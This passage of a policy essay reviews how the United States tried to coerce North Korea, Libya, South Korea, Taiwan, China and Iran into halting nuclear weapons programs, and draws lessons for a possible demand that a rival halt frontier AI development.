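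Washington made no demand, so the case is missing from the record of compellent threats and is weak evidence about how China would have responded to one. A joint Soviet and American ultimatum might have had a better chance, as LeMay thought, but Khrushchev refused and the idea was never tested. The case is better evidence about the coercing state, because American officials could not find a threat they thought worth making, even with an enormous lead in nuclear weapons over a much poorer country.

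American officials could do without a demand that China halt its program because they expected to deter China after it had the bomb. A government that expects rough parity in AI could reason the same way about a rival's program, but one that feared a rival would gain a decisive strategic advantage could not rely on deterrence and might accept risks that President Johnson refused to take.

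## North Korea, 1993 to the present

Unlike China in 1964, North Korea received the American demand directly and repeatedly. Since 1993 the United States has told it to stop making bomb material, dismantle its plants and give up its weapons, and has backed these demands with sanctions, threats of force and offers of aid. The best result was an eight-year freeze on plutonium production.

### The crisis of 1993–94

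North Korea had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them. In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, found signs that the country had separated more plutonium than it had admitted. The agency asked to inspect two waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the withdrawal in June, a day before it was due to take effect.

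The dispute became dangerous in May 1994, when North Korea began unloading about 8,000 fuel rods from a small reactor at Yongbyon, its main nuclear complex. The rods held enough plutonium for about five bombs, and unloading them destroyed evidence of how much plutonium North Korea had made before. The Clinton administration sought UN sanctions, which North Korea said it would treat as an act of war. A North Korean negotiator had already warned that a war would turn Seoul into a "sea of fire".

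William Perry, the secretary of defense, had the Pentagon prepare a conventional strike on Yongbyon. Perry was confident it would destroy the site without spreading much radiation, but he expected it to start a war. Seoul is about 50 kilometers from the border, within range of North Korean artillery. Military planners estimated that the first 90 days of fighting would kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops. General Gary Luck, who commanded American forces in Korea, thought a full-scale war could kill a million people.

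Former president Jimmy Carter broke the deadlock in June by flying to Pyongyang. Kim Il Sung, North Korea's founder and leader, told Carter he would freeze the program while the two governments negotiated. Carter announced this on television while Clinton's advisers were discussing whether to send more troops to Korea. Kim died in July, but his son and successor, Kim Jong Il, continued the talks. American pressure may well have made Kim Il Sung more willing to deal, but the freeze came with an American offer, so the case doesn't show that the threat would have worked without one.

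### The Agreed Framework

The two governments signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994, which ended an 18-month crisis by the count of the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. The United States, South Korea and Japan set up a consortium, KEDO, to carry out their side of it. KEDO lists four facilities that the freeze covered:

- a working 5-megawatt reactor at Yongbyon
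- a partly built plant at Yongbyon for separating plutonium from used fuel
- a 50-megawatt reactor under construction at Yongbyon
- a 200-megawatt reactor under construction at Taechon

In return, North Korea would get two light-water reactors, a type whose byproducts are harder to use in weapons. According to NTI, an American nuclear security group, the reactors would supply about 2,000 megawatts and were due by 2003. North Korea would also receive 150,000 tons of heavy fuel oil by October 1995, then 500,000 tons a year until the first reactor was complete. The United States promised formal assurances that it would not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against North Korea.

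The order of steps differed greatly from Baruch's. North Korea had to freeze its plants at once, but the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* explains that full inspections would come later and dismantlement after that. North Korea didn't have to account for its past plutonium until much of the first new reactor was in place. Under this order, neither side had to give up all its leverage first. North Korea could restart its old plants if the new reactors never came, and the United States could stop building if North Korea cheated.

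For eight years North Korea made no new plutonium at Yongbyon, while IAEA inspectors monitored the site and the fuel rods stayed in sealed cans. North Korea never finished its two larger reactors, which American officials had expected to produce enough plutonium for roughly 30 bombs a year. Few compellent demands have prevented so much weapons production, although the United States also had to supply a good deal of oil in return.

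### Who broke the deal

In October 2002 James Kelly, an American diplomat, went to Pyongyang and accused North Korea of secretly working to enrich uranium, a second way to make bomb material. The Americans said North Korean officials admitted it, but North Korea later denied having done so. KEDO stopped the oil shipments in November, and in December North Korea expelled the inspectors and began restarting Yongbyon. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and soon began separating plutonium from the 8,000 rods.

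Washington argued that North Korea had cheated. The framework's freeze named only the plutonium facilities, but the framework also required North Korea to take steps to implement a 1992 declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment. According to the encyclopedia article *Agreed Framework*, Joel Wit, who coordinated the deal at the State Department until 2000, said that American officials had known about the cheating since 1998.

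North Korea argued that the United States had broken its promises first. KEDO poured the first concrete for the new reactors only in August 2002, so they could not have been ready by 2003. Oil shipments often arrived late, and Washington had done little to normalize relations. In January 2002 President George W. Bush called North Korea part of an "axis of evil", which was hard to reconcile with an assurance against attack.

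Both complaints have merit. North Korea's enrichment work was a serious breach, and the American delays gave it a reason to keep a second route to the bomb open. But North Korea may have started that work for reasons unrelated to the delays, and nobody outside Pyongyang knows whether prompt deliveries would have prevented it.

Cutting off the oil was probably a poor response. The enrichment program was years from producing much, and by 2007 American intelligence was less sure how far it had got. By punishing North Korea for that program, Washington lost the freeze on its plutonium, which was ready to use. A partial AI halt could present the same choice. If A caught B training at a hidden site, A would have to decide whether to impose the full penalty and risk losing the halt at every site it could inspect.

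### Action for action

China, Japan, Russia and South Korea joined the two governments in the six-party talks, which began in August 2003. On 19 September 2005 North Korea promised to abandon "all nuclear weapons and existing nuclear programs", in the words of the Chinese negotiator (RFE/RL 2005). The United States affirmed that it did not intend to attack North Korea.

In the *Joint Statement of the Fourth Round of the Six-Party Talks* (U.S. State Department, 2005), the six governments also agreed to proceed by "commitment for commitment, action for action". Each side would take a step as the other took one, so that neither had to trust the other for long. But they had not agreed on what the steps were or which ones matched. The State Department expected to discuss the sequence in early November, according to the announcement reproduced by Arms Control Wonk (2005). The day after the joint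 statement, North Korea said it would not disarm until it had a light-water reactor, while Washington wanted disarmament before any talk of a reactor.

A separate American penalty then stalled the talks. Four days before the joint statement, the US Treasury had named Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, as a money-laundering concern because of its North Korean business. The Macau authorities froze about $25 million in North Korean accounts, and banks elsewhere began refusing North Korean customers. Treasury officials said they were enforcing the law against counterfeiting and laundering. North Korea saw the move as a new sanction, imposed just as it had agreed to disarm, and refused to continue the talks until it got the money back.

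On 9 October 2006 North Korea tested its first nuclear device, which used plutonium. The explosion was small, but four months later Washington agreed to resolve the bank dispute as part of a deal to shut Yongbyon again. Returning the money took until June 2007 because banks were afraid to handle it even with American permission. The same fear had made the penalty effective, which is close to what Pauly calls the assurance dilemma. Financial sanctions on a rival's AI companies could be just as hard to reverse.

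North Korea shut Yongbyon in July 2007 and blew up the reactor's cooling tower in June 2008. That month it reportedly declared 37 kilograms of plutonium, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks nuclear arsenals. The two sides then disagreed again over the order of steps. The Bush administration wanted North Korea to accept detailed verification, including soil and waste samples, but North Korea said this belonged to a later phase. The talks collapsed in December 2008. North Korea expelled the inspectors in April 2009 and tested a second bomb in May. In 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a working enrichment plant.

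### Threats and summits, 2017–19

By 2017 Kim Jong Un, Kim Jong Il's son and successor, was testing missiles that could reach the United States. In August President Trump threatened "fire and fury", and in September he told the United Nations that the United States might have to "totally destroy" North Korea. With China's support, the Security Council banned most North Korean exports and limited the country's fuel imports. In 2018 Chinese imports from North Korea fell by almost 90%.

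North Korea kept testing as the pressure grew. It exploded its largest bomb in September 2017 and launched its longest-range missile on 29 November, when Kim declared his nuclear force complete. He then stopped the tests and offered to talk. Trump's supporters could reasonably credit the threats and sanctions, but the timing also fits the possibility that Kim had finished the tests he needed most. Even if he did yield to pressure, he kept the weapons he already had.

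The first summit nearly fell through after the Americans invoked Libya as a model for North Korea. Libya gave up its nuclear program in 2003, and its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, died in a 2011 uprising that NATO had backed with air strikes. In April 2018 John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, said the administration had the "Libya model" in mind, by which he meant fast and complete disarmament. Kim Kye Gwan, a North Korean vice foreign minister, replied that the world knew what had happened to Libya, and that it was absurd to compare a nuclear-armed state with one that had barely begun developing nuclear weapons.

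Trump tried to reassure Kim Jong Un by promising that Kim would stay in power. But he also said that without a deal, North Korea would probably be destroyed as Libya had been, and Vice President Mike Pence repeated the warning. North Korea therefore heard its rivals cite Libya both as an example of compliance and as a warning against refusal. When another North Korean official called Pence a "political dummy", Trump canceled the summit, then revived it a week later.

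Trump and Kim met in Singapore on 12 June 2018. Kim agreed to "work toward complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula", and Trump promised security guarantees and suspended large military exercises with South Korea. Their statement included no deadline, inspection terms or order of steps. It also didn't define denuclearization, which North Korea had long taken to include an end to American nuclear protection of the South.

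The United States and North Korea tried to settle these questions in Hanoi on 27 and 28 February 2019. North Korea's foreign minister, Ri Yong Ho, described his country's offer afterward, and American officials and later press reports described the American offer.

| | What it offered | What it wanted in return |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | To dismantle Yongbyon with American experts present, and to promise in writing to end nuclear and long-range missile tests | An end to the parts of five UN sanctions resolutions that hurt the civilian economy |
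| United States | Sanctions relief and help with economic development, mostly after disarmament | All nuclear weapons and bomb fuel, a full declaration of the program, and the dismantling of all nuclear, chemical and biological weapons facilities |

Trump said Kim had wanted all sanctions lifted. Ri answered that North Korea had asked for relief from only five of eleven resolutions. Those five, however, did nearly all the economic damage. American officials knew of at least one enrichment site outside Yongbyon. On Kim's terms, the United States would have given up most of its economic pressure while North Korea kept its bombs and could still make more. The Security Council would have had trouble restoring the sanctions, because China or Russia could veto them.

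Trump's terms required Kim to hand over the weapons that protected him and then wait for relief. If a later president went back on the deal, Kim would have had nothing left to bargain with. Each side therefore had good reason to reject the other's order of steps. An obvious compromise was to trade part of Yongbyon for relief from some of the sanctions. Stephen Biegun, the American envoy, had said in January that Washington was ready to move on its commitments "simultaneously and in parallel" with North Korea, but in March he ruled out disarming North Korea in stages.

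Kim then set a deadline of his own, giving Washington until the end of 2019 to change its position. It didn't, and he announced that he no longer felt bound by his halt to testing.

### A smaller demand by 2026

SIPRI estimated that North Korea had about 60 nuclear warheads in January 2026 and enough material for at least 90, but found no public evidence that it had an operational warhead for its intercontinental missiles. In August the IAEA identified a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon, with room for up to 28 cascades, the linked groups of centrifuges that enrich uranium. ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA* (2026) reported that an annex to the enrichment site at Kangson, near Pyongyang, had apparently begun operating in January. By late October North Korea had finished the outside of another extension at Yongbyon, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension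 complete* (2026). The IAEA relies largely on satellite images because it has had no inspectors in the country since 2009.

Washington still officially demands that North Korea disarm. In March 2026 it joined Japan and South Korea in affirming a "steadfast commitment to the complete denuclearization of North Korea" (Japan's mission in Vienna, *Trilateral Statement*, 2026). By August the demand looked less firm. Trump declined to tell a reporter whether denuclearization was his goal, and the State Department omitted the word from its summary of a call with South Korea's foreign minister (Park, *North Korea denuclearization missing from US readout*, 2026). Within days the department restated the goal (The Korea Times, *State Dept. reaffirms US commitment to 'complete' denuclearization of N. Korea*, 2026).

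In November the Wall Street Journal reported that American officials had considered asking for much less. According to Kim Hyo-jin's (2026) summary of the report for the South Korean news site iNews24, they had discussed a statement that would neither recognize North Korea as a nuclear power nor demand that it dismantle its program. They also discussed declaring the Korean War over and opening liaison offices. In exchange, North Korea would limit nuclear and missile tests. Pyongyang set conditions that Washington could not accept, and no meeting took place. The White House said that its position on denuclearization had not changed, and an administration official denied any effort to arrange a summit.

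Kim Jong Un showed little interest in even this smaller demand. Days after ignoring Trump's offer to meet, he visited plants that make bomb material and called for more weapons, according to PBS News' *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons* (2026). In early December he made a state visit to Beijing. Feng (2026), in *On North Korea's nukes, Donald Trump has set himself up for failure*, notes that neither government's account of the visit mentioned denuclearization, and argues that Kim will agree to a summit only if the United States accepts his bombs.

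Moon Chung-in, a South Korean scholar, told Bahk (2026) in *Denuclearization can no longer be on agenda for US-NK talks* that North Korea would reject any talks about denuclearization. He would negotiate limits and reductions first and leave elimination for later. Leif-Eric Easley, a professor in Seoul, warned in The Jerusalem Post's *Will Donald Trump be able to get North Korea back* that a summit without denuclearization would weaken deterrence and divide Washington from its allies. Moon is probably right about what North Korea would accept. Easley's objection concerns what other states would learn from such a summit. If a state drops a demand after thirty years, the next state it tries to coerce is likely to remember.

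### Why the demand failed

The danger to Seoul from North Korean artillery explains why the United States never attacked. It can't explain why North Korea accepted a nuclear freeze in 1994 but refused to disarm in 2019, because the artillery threatened the city in both years. The artillery mainly made American threats of war less believable, which left Washington dependent on sanctions and promises.

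Sanctions depended on enforcement by China, which handles most of North Korea's trade and has usually feared the country's collapse more than its nuclear weapons. When China did enforce them in 2017 and 2018, they hurt enough for Kim to make relief his main request at Hanoi, but they didn't persuade him to disarm. Since then he has gained a second protector by sending troops to fight for Russia, which in 2024 vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions.

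The Agreed Framework failed mainly because of broken promises. Clinton had made an executive agreement, not a treaty, and depended on Congress for money to carry it out. His opponents won control of Congress less than three weeks after the signing, which gave North Korea reason to doubt that American promises would outlast his presidency. The United States also had reason to distrust North Korea, which was secretly pursuing uranium enrichment.

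North Korea probably became harder to persuade over time. In 1994 Washington was asking it to freeze a program that, by American estimates, had separated enough plutonium for one or two bombs at most. By 2019 Washington was asking it to give up a finished arsenal, after Kim had seen Gaddafi overthrown and killed despite ending his own nuclear program. It may be that no offer would ever have been enough, since North Korea enriched uranium during the freeze, rebuilt after each deal and now calls its nuclear status irreversible. But a government that valued the bomb above everything would have been unlikely to leave its plutonium sealed for eight years. North Korea's archives are closed, so historians can't check what its leaders privately wanted the way Pauly could for Iraq and South Africa.

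If AI follows this pattern, A would do better to seek a limited halt early than a complete one later. North Korea could seal its fuel rods and still have the plutonium if the deal failed, but B could not recover the time lost to a halt unless A also paused or made up for the delay.

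## Libya, South Korea and Taiwan: programs that stopped

Three governments gave up nuclear weapons programs under American pressure. In 1976 South Korea gave up the plant its program depended on, Taiwan backed down several times between 1976 and 1988, and Libya ended its program in 2003. None had separated enough plutonium or enriched enough uranium for a bomb, so each had much less to surrender than North Korea did at Hanoi.

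### Libya's bargain

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. Three years later the United States and Britain charged two Libyan intelligence agents. Gaddafi refused to hand them over, so the UN Security Council banned flights and arms sales to Libya in 1992. In 1993 it also froze Libyan funds abroad and banned the sale of some oil equipment to Libya. The United States had its own, broader sanctions.

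Gaddafi surrendered the suspects in April 1999. Britain and the United States had agreed to hold the trial in the Netherlands under Scottish law, and the UN secretary general, Kofi Annan, had assured Gaddafi in writing that the trial would not be used to undermine his regime. The Security Council then suspended its sanctions. In August 2003 Libya agreed to pay the victims' families $2.7 billion. The United States said it would keep its own sanctions until Libya gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs.

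American, British and Libyan officials had been meeting in secret since May 1999. Martin Indyk, who led the American side, later wrote that Libya offered at the first meeting to end its weapons programs. The Americans dealt with Lockerbie first, because the victims' families insisted on it and because American intelligence saw no urgent threat from the programs. Meanwhile, Libya kept buying nuclear technology. In 2000 it received two advanced centrifuges and ordered 10,000 more, and about a year later it got a bomb design from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. By March 2003 British officials thought Libya was ready to bargain seriously over its weapons programs.

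In early October 2003 the United States and its allies stopped the BBC China, a German-owned ship, at the Italian port of Taranto and found centrifuge equipment bound for Libya. Until then Libyan officials had spoken only in general terms about letting foreign experts in. Soon afterward American and British teams began inspecting Libyan laboratories and weapons sites.

On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would end its nuclear and chemical weapons programs, give up its longer-range missiles and accept immediate inspections. In January 2004 the United States flew about 25 tons of documents and equipment out of Libya, and in March a ship carried away more than 1,000 tons, including the remaining centrifuge parts. The United States began easing its sanctions in April.

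### What persuaded Gaddafi

Libya made its announcement nine months after the invasion of Iraq and six days after American troops captured Saddam Hussein. President Bush and Vice President Cheney said the war had persuaded Gaddafi. *Who “Won” Libya?*, a 2005 study by Jentleson and Whytock, concludes that American force was one influence but probably not the most important.

They compare three periods. In the 1980s President Reagan imposed sanctions, bombed Libya and tried to overthrow Gaddafi, but Libya became more defiant. In the 1990s Washington stopped trying to overthrow him and won UN support for sanctions, but it refused to negotiate and got only partial concessions. After 1999 it negotiated directly and rewarded Libya for each step it took. Since bombing had failed in the first period, the threat of force can't by itself explain the success in the third.

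Jentleson and Whytock also examine Libya's economy and internal politics. Its oil fields ran largely on American technology, and by 1999 the national oil company was searching junkyards for spare parts. Hard-liners had been arguing with officials who wanted foreign investment, and in 1998 Gaddafi sided with the officials. The sanctions therefore hurt people who had some influence over him.

Gaddafi's offer of May 1999, four years before the invasion of Iraq, is the best evidence that he didn't need the war to persuade him. But he ordered the 10,000 centrifuges after making the offer. He may have wanted something more valuable to trade, or he may have hoped to get sanctions relief and keep a secret program. The interception of the BBC China made the second plan much harder, because it showed him how much Washington and London knew. American officials didn't have comparable knowledge of China's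 program in 1964.

Gaddafi asked for assurances throughout, and his insistence that the United States give up the goal of removing him was one of the last obstacles in 2003. Some American officials wanted to ask for more. Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, reportedly proposed adding democracy and human rights to the agenda, and British officials persuaded the White House to keep John Bolton off the negotiating team. Jentleson and Whytock call the repeated assurances "absolutely crucial". They were probably necessary, but Gaddafi had kept buying centrifuges after receiving a similar assurance in 1999. Sanctions, assurances and exposure seem to have worked together, and a single case can't show how much each contributed.

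### Gaddafi's fall in 2011

In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi, and his forces attacked them. At least 1,000 people had died before the foreign intervention, according to *Ten Myths About the 2011 Intervention in Libya* (2016). In March the Security Council authorized force to protect civilians, and American, British and French forces began air and missile strikes two days later. NATO soon took command. On 20 October its aircraft hit Gaddafi's convoy as he fled Sirte, and rebels caught and killed him.

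Within days of the first strikes on Libya, North Korea's foreign ministry said the United States had used promises of security to disarm the country and had then attacked it. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, reminded an audience in Mashhad that Gaddafi had loaded his nuclear equipment onto a ship and handed it to the West, and contrasted Libya's position with Iran's.

Western governments could reply that they intervened because of the killings, and that nobody had promised in 2003 to protect Gaddafi from a revolt. This is a fair defense of their motives, but it would hardly reassure another dictator, since a nuclear-armed Libya might have kept NATO out. Libya probably would not have had a bomb by 2011, but the lesson other governments drew didn't depend on that. Jentleson and Whytock had recommended offering Iran and North Korea the same kind of assurance that Libya received, and after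 2011 such an offer was much harder to believe.

### South Korea and the French plant

President Park Chung-hee began a secret weapons program, Project 890, in the early 1970s, after the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in South Korea. His government contracted with a French company for a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials discovered the program in late 1974. They calculated that even this small plant could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about three bombs.

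The Ford administration demanded only that South Korea cancel the plant. South Korean officials said it was for research, so they could give it up without admitting to a weapons program. They refused in September and October 1975. *The United States and South Korea’s Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) describes their resentment that Japan could buy a much larger French plant without American objections. The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, answered that Japan did not border North Korea.

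In November two senior State Department officials, Habib and Lord (1975), urged Secretary of State Henry Kissinger in *Korean Reprocessing* to take a tougher approach. They recommended warning Seoul that it would lose $249 million in American credits for a power reactor, along with future nuclear cooperation. They did not propose cutting off reactor fuel already under contract or threatening the alliance. They suspected that South Korea was partly bluffing and that it expected Washington to back down. This fits Miller's finding that sanctions can stop a dependent state that underestimated the risk. As a fallback they suggested a moratorium on the plant, which would let Park retreat without embarrassment.

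It is less clear whether Washington later threatened to withdraw its protection. Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* describes an American threat to rupture the alliance. But the British ambassador in Seoul recorded Sneider as saying he had orders to warn Park that the United States would end all economic aid and remove its nuclear weapons from South Korea. Those steps would have weakened American protection without ending it.

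Gerzhoy (2015) argues in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* that security guarantees alone may not stop an ally from seeking the bomb, and that the protector may also have to threaten to abandon the ally. The argument is based on the case of West Germany, which pursued nuclear weapons between 1954 and 1969. Such a threat was risky in South Korea, because Park had started the program out of fear that the Americans would leave. The Ford administration therefore also promised to keep American troops in the country.

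Washington had help from the other suppliers. France would accept cancellation if its company was compensated. Canada, which was selling South Korea a reactor, had already pressed it to ratify the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and now wanted an assurance about the plant. South Korea gave that assurance in January 1976, and the reactor sale went ahead the next day, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023). Compliance was fairly easy to check because only a few countries could sell such a plant, international inspectors had access under the treaty, and the United States had secured a veto over reprocessing fuel from the reactors it supplied.

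History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* reports that Kissinger agreed with his Canadian counterpart that they had delivered a "knockout blow". Park seems to have ended Project 890 by late 1976, but some research continued. In 1977 President Carter ordered further troop withdrawals, which revived the original motive for the program. What remained of it ended only after Chun Doo-hwan seized power in 1980 and needed American support. The next year the Reagan administration promised to maintain troop levels.

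### Taiwan's repeated promises

Taiwan had a Canadian research reactor of the same model as the one that produced the plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test. In September 1976 the American ambassador, Leonard Unger, demanded that no reprocessing take place on the island. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo agreed, and his government publicly renounced nuclear weapons.

The following January an American team inspected Taiwan's nuclear research institute and concluded that much of its work had more to do with bombs than with electricity. An inspector also found an opening in the reactor's fuel pond that international safeguards did not cover. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) describes the much broader demand that followed in March. Taiwan had to suspend the reactor, end its work on enrichment and heavy water, send its plutonium to the United States, and avoid anything that Washington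 judged useful for a nuclear explosive. Chiang gave in, and most of the institute's staff were told that the reactor was down for routine maintenance.

If Taiwan had refused, it would have risked losing American nuclear cooperation, which its power program needed for reactors and fuel. Burr describes no explicit threat to withdraw military protection. Washington was already preparing to end its defense treaty with Taiwan so that it could recognize the government in Beijing. This made Taiwan more vulnerable to American pressure but also gave it a stronger reason to want a bomb.

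American officials returned in 1978 because they suspected secret enrichment work. Chiang, by then president, complained that the United States treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate", but then gave a broader assurance than before. Inspection visits continued, and the CIA recruited agents inside the nuclear program.

In January 1988 the institute's deputy director, Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, disappeared with his family while on vacation. Soon afterward American officials found a hot cell at the institute, a shielded room where workers can separate plutonium. The room violated Taiwan's earlier promises, and the Reagan administration made Taiwan dismantle it and shut down the reactor. President Lee Teng-hui signed another renunciation.

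In a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, Burr (2007) called the American campaign of the 1970s successful but thought it offered little encouragement for dealing with Iran. Even in Taiwan, success took four rounds of pressure over twelve years. Few governments would let a foreign power inspect their laboratories so often, and Taiwan accepted the inspections because it had no other protector.

### Whether these conditions hold for China

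| | Libya | South Korea | Taiwan | China and frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the United States | Oil technology and investment | Troops, credit and reactors | Security, reactors and fuel | Advanced chips, already restricted |
| How far the program had come | Centrifuges tested without uranium | Plant ordered but not delivered | Reactor running, no plutonium separated for a bomb | Released models three to eight months behind |
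| Privacy of the demand | Secret until the announcement | Mostly private, with some leaks | Mostly private, with some leaks | No known demand, but a private channel exists |
| Promise to stop pressing | Believed in 2003, discredited in 2011 | Supported by the alliance, shaken in 1977 | Weak, since Washington kept returning | Very weak |

South Korea and Taiwan relied on the United States to defend them against a stronger enemy, whereas China's armed forces mainly prepare to fight the United States. China wants American chips, but Washington already withholds many of the best ones. Libya is the closest parallel because Washington's main inducement there was to restore something it had cut off. But Libya had failed to make its own spare parts, and China can put far more money and engineering talent into replacing what it can't buy.

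The second condition does not hold for Chinese AI. Libya, South Korea and Taiwan gave up programs that might never have produced a bomb, and American intelligence reported in 1975 that the obstacles had already sobered South Korean officials. But Chinese companies have working models and many users.

Privacy is more achievable, because American officials could raise a demand quietly in the new AI dialogue with Beijing. But the secret would be hard to keep for long, because developers around the world would notice if Chinese companies stopped releasing better models.

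The promise would be hardest to provide. When South Korea gave up its plant, the United States still had thousands of nuclear weapons, which did not trouble Seoul because they protected it. But China would have to stop while the United States kept building systems that Beijing expects to face in a conflict.

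## Iran, 2002 to the present

Iran had no American alliance to lose, unlike South Korea and Taiwan, and it has not built a bomb, unlike North Korea. For more than twenty years, other governments have pressed it to limit or stop uranium enrichment, the process of raising the share of the isotope uranium-235. Power reactors mostly use uranium enriched to 3–5%, and weapons use about 90%. Most of the enrichment work comes in the early stages, so uranium at 60% is already close to weapons grade. Iran says its program is peaceful.

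The table lists each demand with the state of the program at the time. The figures come from IAEA reports, with the older stockpile figures converted to the weight of the uranium alone.

| Date | Main demand | Centrifuges installed | Highest enrichment | Enriched uranium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Suspend enrichment | About 160 | Small tests only | Almost none |
| November 2013 | Suspend, under UN sanctions | About 19,000 | 20% | About 5,000 kg |
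| 2016 to May 2018 | Enrich within limits | About 6,100 | 3.67% | At most 203 kg |
| June 2025 | Enrich nothing | Roughly 20,000 | 60% | 9,875 kg, including 441 kg at 60% |
| November 2026 | Cut enrichment and give up the stockpile | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### A suspension without a settlement, 2003–05

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. IAEA inspectors saw about 160 finished centrifuges there the following February. Keeping the plant secret was not clearly illegal, because the rules Iran then followed let a state wait to declare a plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. But inspectors soon found that Iran had imported uranium and run experiments without declaring either, which broke its obligations.

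In September 2003 the IAEA's board told Iran to suspend enrichment and gave it until the end of October to account for its past work. Iran risked referral to the UN Security Council, which could impose sanctions. American troops had also recently overthrown the government of neighboring Iraq. Britain, France and Germany offered Iran easier access to modern technology, and on 21 October it agreed to suspend enrichment. In December it signed the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access.

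American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped designing a weapon in the autumn of 2003, mainly because of international pressure. If they were right, Iran made the most important concession of the dispute before the Security Council imposed any sanctions.

Iran called the suspension voluntary and temporary, while the Europeans, backed by Washington, wanted it to become permanent. Hassan Rouhani, Iran's chief negotiator, later told an Iranian audience that the country had used the talks to finish a uranium conversion plant at Isfahan. In March 2005 Iran offered to limit itself to a small enrichment plant under constant inspection. In August the Europeans responded by offering trade and nuclear cooperation if Iran agreed not to enrich at all. Iran rejected the offer and restarted the conversion plant, and in February 2006 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security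 Council.

### Sanctions and centrifuges, 2006–12

The Security Council made the demand binding in July 2006 and gave Iran one month to comply. The United States, China, Russia and the three European governments had already offered reactors, guaranteed fuel and relief from some trade restrictions, but Iran had to suspend enrichment before talks could begin. Iran said it would talk without that condition. In December the Council banned nuclear and missile trade with Iran, and it passed further sanctions in 2007, 2008 and 2010.

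Iran kept expanding its enrichment program. It had one working group of 164 centrifuges in April 2006, about 3,000 by late 2007 and more than 8,000 by late 2009. In 2009 Western governments exposed a second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow. Sabotage slowed the work somewhat. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, probably wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, but Iran replaced them within months.

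A smaller bargain nearly succeeded in October 2009. Iran would have sent 1,200 kg of low-enriched uranium gas abroad and received fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. Its negotiators accepted this in principle, but politicians from several factions at home attacked the deal, and Iran backed out. In February 2010 it began enriching uranium to 20%. Brazil and Turkey persuaded it to accept a similar swap that May. By then Iran had made far more low-enriched uranium, so the swap would have removed a smaller share of the stockpile, and the United States went ahead with new sanctions instead.

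The penalties became much heavier in 2012. Foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank now risked punishment under American law, and the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to just over 1 million in 2013, and the country's currency lost more than half its value.

### Why the talks of 2013–15 succeeded

American and Iranian officials began meeting secretly in Oman in July 2012. In March 2013 the Americans said that President Obama might accept an enrichment program if Iran agreed to strict limits and inspections. Rouhani won Iran's presidential election in June on a promise to repair the economy. In November Iran, the United States and five other powers signed an interim deal. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5% and expanding its program, and in return received about $7 billion in sanctions relief.

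The final deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, followed on 14 July 2015. Its main limits were:

- 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz, for ten years
- no enrichment above 3.67%, for fifteen years
- a stockpile of no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium gas, for fifteen years
- no enrichment at Fordow, for fifteen years

American officials estimated that Iran would now need at least a year to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months. Iran had to act before the main nuclear sanctions ended. It shipped about 11,000 kg of low-enriched uranium to Russia, removed about 13,000 centrifuges and filled the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete. The IAEA confirmed these steps on 16 January 2016, and the sanctions ended the same day.

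The deal also got around the Security Council veto, which had preoccupied Bernard Baruch in 1946. If any of the other parties complained that Iran was cheating, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them off. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief but not the return of sanctions.

Supporters of sanctions say that economic pain forced Iran to accept the nuclear deal. The deal did come soon after the heaviest sanctions, and Rouhani had campaigned on the damage they did. Iran also accepted far tighter limits than it would probably have offered without sanctions.

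Iran increased its number of centrifuges more than a hundredfold while under UN sanctions, as its foreign minister, Javad Zarif, often pointed out. In 2005, when it was under much less pressure, it had offered to accept only a small enrichment plant. One explanation is that Western governments finally got a deal because they stopped demanding zero enrichment. The United States made that concession in Oman three months before Rouhani's election, so his victory can't explain it.

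Both changes probably mattered. In the earlier inequality, sanctions raised what Iran lost by refusing, and dropping the demand for zero enrichment lowered what it lost by complying. The closest thing to a test of which mattered more came after 2018, when the United States combined even heavier sanctions with a demand for zero enrichment, and Iran expanded its program. That suggests sanctions alone could not have worked, although by then Iran had another reason to refuse.

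### The American withdrawal

The Obama administration never submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty. In March 2015, before the negotiators had finished, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018. The IAEA had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits, except that its stock of heavy water, a material used in some reactors, had twice slightly exceeded the limit.

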